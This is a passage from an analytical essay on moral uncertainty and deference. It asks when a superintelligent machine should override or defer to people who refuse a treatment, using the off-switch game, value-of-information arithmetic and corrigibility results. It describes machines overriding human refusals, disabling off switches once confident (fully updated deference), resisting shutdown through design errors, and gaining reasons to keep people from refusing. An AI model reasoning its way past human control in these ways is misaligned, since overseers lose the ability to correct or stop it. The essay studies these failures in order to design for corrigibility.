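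A more cautious approach is to use a robustness test, trusting a verdict only if it holds for every defensible value of k. MacAskill and colleagues suggest something close to this for theories that leave some values incomparable. The agent considers every way of filling in the missing comparisons that is consistent with the theory, and one option is more appropriate than another only if it has the higher expected choiceworthiness on all of them. The robustness test applies the same idea to comparisons between theories.

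Suppose that the defensible values of k run from 1 to 10. Advise then passes the test, because it has a higher total than Override and Defer throughout that range. Passing also means that the verdict avoids the two envelopes problem. If Advise is ahead at every defensible k, it is ahead on average whatever the probabilities. This is also true in rights units, because the conversion divides each lead by a positive number. In the last example, k could be 100, at which Defer beats Advise, so the test doesn't guarantee that Advise leads in both units, although it does have the highest average in each.

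If Override and Defer are the only options, neither passes the test, because the range includes values on both sides of 2, but the machine still has to do something. A designer could tell it to defer whenever the test gives no answer, but that would be a separate decision in favour of deference, like making Defer the disagreement point in a negotiation. MacAskill's warning that an agent can often reasonably choose among several comparisons fully applies here.

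The test can favour overriding people's choices. When each refusal left other people 1,000 units worse off, the exchange rate k had to be above about 131 for Defer to beat Override. If no defensible value of k is that high, the test favours Override over Defer, and anyone who objects has to challenge the credences or the values within the theories.

The test's verdict depends on how wide the range of k is, and no method for setting its limits is agreed. If k could be any positive number, no option in the refused treatment case would pass. The estimates from thresholds and from easier judgements suggest limits but don't establish them, and a designer who wanted a particular verdict could get it by narrowing the range. Anyone who proposes a range should therefore have to defend its limits without referring to the decision at hand.

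The test also takes the machine's credences as given. Suppose they are 0.70 in the welfare view, 0.20 in the preference view and 0.10 in the rights view. Advise then beats Override only if k is above about 2.9, so it no longer passes the test when k ranges from 1 to 10. A machine that is much less confident in the rights view needs a higher k to justify even the compromise.

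## Whether the uncertainty lasts and what human choices can teach a machine

The methods so far take the machine's credences as fixed. But a superintelligence would go on thinking about ethics and observing people, and its credences would presumably change. This gives it another reason to defer. If it leaves a refusal in force for now, it may find out whether overriding people would be wrong before it does something it can't undo. This reason requires only that the machine could be mistaken and could learn better, whereas the asymmetry argument requires some theory to count an override as wrong in itself.

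### The value of information

The value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before choosing. Suppose k is 1 and the machine can only override or defer. If it acts now, it chooses Override, with a total of 9. If it could first learn which theory is true, it would choose Override on the welfare view, worth 20, and Defer on each of the other two, worth 10. Its expected result would be

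0.45 × 20 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 = 14.5

Learning is therefore worth up to 5.5 units, all of which comes from cases where the machine would otherwise have overridden people wrongly.

When k is 3, the gain comes from correcting the opposite mistake. If the machine acted now, it would defer, for a total of 12.5 units. Full knowledge would raise the total to 21.5, because the machine would treat people if the welfare view is true. So learning can lead a cautious machine to override people, as well as restrain one that was about to override them.

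Information is valuable only if it could change the decision. When k is 1, Override stays ahead of Defer as long as the machine's credence in the welfare view is above one third, so an inquiry that could not lower that credence below 0.40 would be worthless. Information is also less valuable when a good compromise is available. If the machine can choose Advise, acting now is already worth 11.05, and full knowledge adds only 3.45.

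The value of information also falls as the machine becomes more confident. When its credence in the welfare view is 0.99, Override is worth 19.8 and full knowledge is worth 19.9, so learning adds 0.1, which almost any loss from delay would outweigh.

### Choices that can't be undone

Suppose the scores in the table build up evenly over two years, and the machine will learn the true theory at the end of the first year. All figures are illustrative. With k at 1, the machine's expected results are as follows:

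| | Override first | Defer first |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can change course after a year | 11.75 | 10 |
| Treatment is permanent | 9 | 10 |
| Treatment is possible only in the first year | 11.75 | 5.5 |

If the machine can stop the treatment after a year, it does best to override first. It gets half of 9 in the first year and half of 14.5 in the second. If the treatment is permanent, it does better to wait, even with the same credences and k. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

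The last row shows that waiting can also be irreversible, because some patients might die in the meantime even if the machine could still treat the survivors later. When treatment is permanent, waiting is better only if fewer than about 22 per cent of the patients would die before the second year.

On the rights view, it is also unclear whether anyone can undo an override. The machine can stop a treatment, but it will still have forced it on people. If the rights view counts the whole wrong from the first day, the two options in the first row tie at 10. An override can also destroy evidence, because the machine will never find out what people would have chosen with more time and better advice.

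### The off-switch game

Waiting is most useful if people can give the machine the information it needs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot designed to do whatever is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the human to either allow the act or switch the robot off.

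A rational human who knows U allows the act when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore gets the robot the benefit of good acts without the harm of bad ones. It is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage of waiting over the next best move is

Δ = min{Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

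The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the act was good, and the second is what it would lose by acting when the act was bad. In the refused treatment case, let U be the value of Override minus that of Defer. When k is 1, U is 20 on the welfare view and −10 on the other two. The terms are 9 and 5.5, so Δ is 5.5, the value of information calculated above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also connect Δ to the value of information, since the robot in effect learns from the human's decision whether U is positive.

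Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is much better than the toddler at judging what it should do. How much human error a machine should tolerate depends on how confident it is. Suppose people are equally likely to pick the right option whichever theory is true. The table shows how high that probability must be for the machine to do better by letting them decide, with k set to 1. All figures are illustrative.

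| Credence in the welfare view | Acting now | Knowing the truth | Reliability people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 9 | 14.5 | 62% |
| 0.70 | 14 | 17 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 99.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

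The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an act as its value rises, and so how well her decisions track U. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human is discerning. It has less reason to wait when it strongly favours one option and she is likely to disagree.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that made it more likely to wait but less useful to the human, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

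Even a rational human may not be enough to make a machine defer if the machine knows things she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a human who wants to delete some files with code that her assistant has obtained. Only she knows her software version, and only the assistant knows which type of code it has. In the best joint plan, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, even though she is rational. A superintelligence would usually know more than the people it serves, so it could often be in the assistant's position.

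### What a refusal shows about ethics

In the off-switch game, the human knows her own interests and the robot doesn't. In the refused treatment case, the machine already knows how the treatment would affect people and that they don't want it, but it doesn't know which moral theory is true. People's choices are evidence about that only if they would tend to choose differently depending on which theory is true.

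Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision if that decision is unrelated to U. The decision is then like a lightning strike that happens to turn the robot off. Suppose people accept treatment 30 per cent of the time whichever theory is true. Leaving the decision to them is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5.5, or 6.55, which is less than the 9 the machine gets by overriding them.

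A refusal might be evidence of this useless kind, since someone who dislikes needles will refuse an injection whether or not he has a right to. To see how strong the link between refusals and the true moral view would have to be, suppose the machine had the table's credences before it heard about the refusal. When k is 1, the refusal changes its choice to Defer only if people are less than about 61 per cent as likely to refuse when the welfare view is true as they are when one of the other views is true.

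People's reasons for refusing could be better moral evidence than the refusal itself. Barrett and Schmidt treated the objections of reasonable people as evidence that a law is wrong, and a patient who explains why nobody may treat him against his will offers the same kind of evidence. The machine could ask people whether forced treatment would wrong them, which is different from asking whether they want the treatment. Advise has an advantage here because it starts a conversation in which people can give such reasons.

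But the machine could accept this evidence and still override people. In the off-switch game, the human's decision matters only for what it reveals about her interests. On the rights view, the machine must respect a refusal even if it learns nothing from it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine like the one in the game obeys shutdown requests under four conditions, one of which is that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed. If the welfare view is true, a population that refuses a beneficial treatment breaks this condition, because it is asking the machine to stop when stopping isn't needed.

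### Carey's objection

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not learn what people actually prefer. The first can happen under some decision rules that depart from expected utility theory. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as MacAskill and Ord are willing to allow, can sometimes prefer to turn down free information before choosing.

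The second problem can arise from a mistake in the machine's design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines machines that, like the robot in the off-switch game, try to satisfy a human while learning what she wants. In its example, a safe act is worth 1 and a risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In one machine in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, which makes the machine calculate that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54.

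The faulty machine is uncertain, as its designers intended, but it prefers the risky act whichever value is correct, so no instruction from the human can change its choice, including an order to shut down. Five per cent of the time, the machine is faulty and the risky act is worth −50. This lowers the expected result by 2.5, more than the human could gain in the best case.

A similar error about ethics would be hard to notice. Suppose the builders left out the rights view, and the machine split its credence between the other two views in the same proportions as before, about 0.69 and 0.31. It would still be uncertain, and learning which view was true would still seem worth up to 3.1 units. But it would treat everything people told it as evidence about happiness or preferences. If a patient objected that it was his body, the machine would conclude only that he had a strong preference.

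One reply is that the machine could give some credence to every theory that could be true, so that enough evidence could in principle correct any mistake. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible values is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations, and the guarantee would hold only if these were free of errors. People want an off switch mainly for when the designers have made a mistake. He therefore thinks we should look for machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works.

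### Fully updated deference

A different objection applies even if the machine has no such error. Suppose people pick the right option 90 per cent of the time and the machine has a credence of 0.45 in the welfare view. Letting people decide is worth 13.05 and overriding them is worth 9, so the machine defers. It then learns everything it can from people and other sources, and its credence rises to 0.99. Letting people decide is now worth 17.91 and overriding them is worth 19.8, so the machine stops deferring even though people are as reliable as before.

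Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. If a machine lets people correct it only because they know something it doesn't, it can do better by learning what they know and then deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then choose.

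Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* argues that a machine should be able to consider that its whole formula for learning from people may be wrong, and that it should not treat this possibility as "just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". If it did, it could extract every update the formula allows and then ignore the people who wrote it. The alternative is hard to describe, since any doubt that affects a decision seems to need some weight.

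Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that if the machine has reasoned well from good evidence, its confidence is probably justified. If the welfare view is true and the machine has discovered this, it ought to treat people. On this reply, the real danger is a badly specified starting point, which is Carey's objection again.

I think the reply is right that the two objections are connected, but it offers little reassurance to the people affected. They can't tell whether the machine is confident because it has found the truth or because its starting point was wrong, since it would override them either way.

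Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off, and an uncertain machine could be safe and useful until then. It might also help people check the next machine. This is a good reason to want machines to be uncertain, though a capable machine might foresee its later confidence and take it into account now.

### Deference to experts

People often defer to experts whose reasoning they can't check, so a superintelligence could perhaps defer to people as experts on ethics or on their own lives. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when it makes sense for a human to delegate to an AI system. The first part of its theory applies equally well to an AI system deciding whether to defer to a human.

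They start from a theorem by Dorst and colleagues (2021) about two agents who have the same values. One agent totally trusts another if, for any quantity and any number t, it would expect the quantity to be at least t on learning that the other does. According to the theorem, an agent should be willing to hand every decision to the other if and only if it totally trusts the other.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with someone who thinks two states of the world are equally likely. An adviser gives whichever state is true a probability of 0.8 in one case and 0.9 in the other. If a bet pays 1 for picking the right state and −1 for picking the wrong one, the person's expected value is 0 from choosing alone and 1 from leaving the choice to the adviser.

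A superintelligence would rarely have total trust in people. If patients expected the treatment to make them miserable, a machine that knew better would not adopt their view. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may also differ, an agent should hand over every decision to another only if learning what the other believes and wants would lead it to share the other's preferences between acts. In the refused treatment case, the machine knows what people believe and want, and it still prefers Override when k is 1.

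More limited deference is easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues show that an agent can rationally delegate a particular kind of decision to another agent who is better informed about it, even if the two disagree a fair amount. The machine might reject people's medical forecasts but accept their judgement of how degrading forced treatment would be. This would help it fill in the rights view's row, but it would still decide for itself how much weight to give that row.

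The same results count against people handing every decision to the machine, unless they have good reason to think its values are very close to theirs. People and the machine could each rationally refuse to defer to the other, and in that case the theory of rational deference doesn't determine who should decide.

### Whether moral uncertainty would last

We have good reasons to expect a superintelligence to become less uncertain about ethics. Many moral disputes depend partly on disputed facts, and a machine that understood minds and societies far better than we do could settle many of these. Other disputes depend on confused concepts or self-interest, and it might identify the confusion or bias in many of them. It could also find arguments that nobody has thought of, or show that a popular theory has consequences its defenders can't accept.

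It is less clear that this would settle the choice between the welfare view and the rights view, because the case already assumes that the machine knows the relevant facts. No agreed test would show that a refusal should count apart from its effects, and no measurement would reveal k. Philosophers also disagree about method, such as whether to give up a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. A machine unsure which method to use would need a method for choosing one, which leads back to the regress problem.

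There may also be no moral fact to discover, however intelligent the machine is. It could still become confident by mistake, or training might leave it confident from the start. So the uncertainty could disappear whether or not the machine had solved the problem.

However, uncertainty that lasts doesn't necessarily support deference. If the machine could never learn which theory was true, it would have no reason to wait for more information. It would compare the totals and, with k at 1, override people. Learning supports deference only while the machine is uncertain, could still find out more, and would find out less if it overrode people now.

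The same applies to k. Suppose the machine thinks that k is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and measures everything in welfare units. Override and Defer then both have an expected value of 9. If the machine could learn the true value of k first, it would get 9 in one case and 12.5 in the other, an average of 10.75, so the information is worth 1.75. If k has no true value, trying to learn it is worth nothing.

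The argument for waiting is strongest if moral truth depends on what people would accept after reflection. Human reflection would then partly determine the answer, so a machine that overrode people could interfere with the process it needed to learn from. It would have reason to protect people's freedom to think and change their minds, even if it could predict much of what they would conclude. But on many versions of the welfare view, moral truth doesn't depend on reflection in this way, so this reason matters only if the machine gives some credence to the view that it does.

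### Credences that change with the situation

So far, the machine's credence in a theory has been the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight an artificial agent gives to a theory should depend on the situation. They treat credences mainly as a measure of how many people support each theory, usually in simplified scenarios, and point out that real situations differ. A machine short of time or computing power may predict consequences badly, so it has a reason to rely less on utilitarianism. There is also a reason to rely less on rule-based theories in a situation that nobody foresaw, because a fixed rule may fit it badly.

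In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save a store of insulin on the left or an unconscious patient on the right. The country is under blockade, so the insulin might save many lives, but the robot can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room, it multiplies the weight of utilitarianism by 0.1 and rescales both weights to sum to 1, which gives about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. For the right room, the weights stay the same.

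If the weights differ between options, MEC can lead to choosing an option that is worse according to every theory. Szabo and Modgil show this with two kinds of utilitarianism, one of which applies a rule about saving lives to the right room.

| | Weight, left | Value, left | Weight, right | Value, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
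| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women could have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if a larger share of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil don't think the result makes the adjustment unreasonable.

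Another difficulty is that adding a constant to a theory's row can change the choice here, though it can't under ordinary MEC. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's values, its preference for the left room is as strong as before, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left. The decision therefore depends on where each theory's zero is set, which mostly didn't matter under the earlier methods.

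Context could change the decision in the refused treatment case. If the machine's forecasts of happiness after forced treatment were unreliable, it might reduce the welfare view's weight for Override to a tenth of its original value. After rescaling, Override's total would fall from 9 to about 1.5, and the machine would defer even when k was 1. But an unreliable forecast isn't evidence against the theory that happiness is what matters. If the forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, the expected benefit would still be 20. It seems better to treat doubts about consequences as factual uncertainty and leave the credences unchanged. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to use their two formulas for adjusting credences.

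### Requiring deference directly

Deference that depends on uncertainty may not last, so the builders could require the machine to defer whatever it believes about ethics. One way is to have the machine subtract a penalty for overriding people from Override's total. When k is 1, a penalty above 3.5 units makes the machine defer. If its credence in the welfare view rises to 0.99, the penalty must exceed 19.7 units. With the original credences, a refusal that would leave other people 1,000 units worse off would require a penalty of more than 450 units.

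Unlike k, such a penalty doesn't shrink as the machine loses confidence in the rights view. But the builders still have to choose its size, and a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite penalty. They could prevent that by giving deference absolute priority over other goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for something like this, as its title indicates. Non-Archimedean utilities allow for a good that no amount of another good can outweigh. Deference would then have the force of an absolute right, whatever the machine's credence in any theory of rights.

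Even so, a machine can meet such a requirement in ways that defeat its purpose. Carey shows this with shutdown. If the builders reward the machine for shutting down, it may shut down when it should be working. If they give it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received after reaching the button, it will allow shutdown when avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but not when avoiding it would leave it slightly better off. A machine penalized for overriding refusals could similarly have reason to prevent people from refusing.

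A corrigible machine allows people to correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general result for agents that maximize a single stream of reward and can either switch off, for no further reward, or tamper with the reward they receive. No single reward function satisfies all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of this type. This suggests that deference may have to be a separate part of the design rather than another term in the reward.

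A machine with a benevolent goal would still need such a requirement. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a machine certain that its goal was human welfare could have reason to protect people but no reason to preserve their power to overrule it.

It also matters whose choices the requirement protects. Operators usually control the off switch, but in the refused treatment case it is the patients who refuse. A machine that always obeyed its operators would treat the patients by force if ordered to. Requiring it to respect every refusal by a patient would prevent this, but it would then have to leave an infectious patient free to harm others. The builders therefore have to decide whose choices count and in which matters. That is partly a moral decision, and they may be uncertain about it themselves.

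The strongest reason for requiring deference directly is the builders' uncertainty about the machine. In Carey's example, if the machine must obey the shutdown command and can't avoid the button, the human can get an expected result of 0.9. Without that requirement, she can't get an expected result above zero. The requirement helps even though the faulty machine has no doubt about its mistaken values. As the machine learns, its uncertainty may shrink to almost nothing, but the builders will still have reason to doubt it until they can check how it became so confident.
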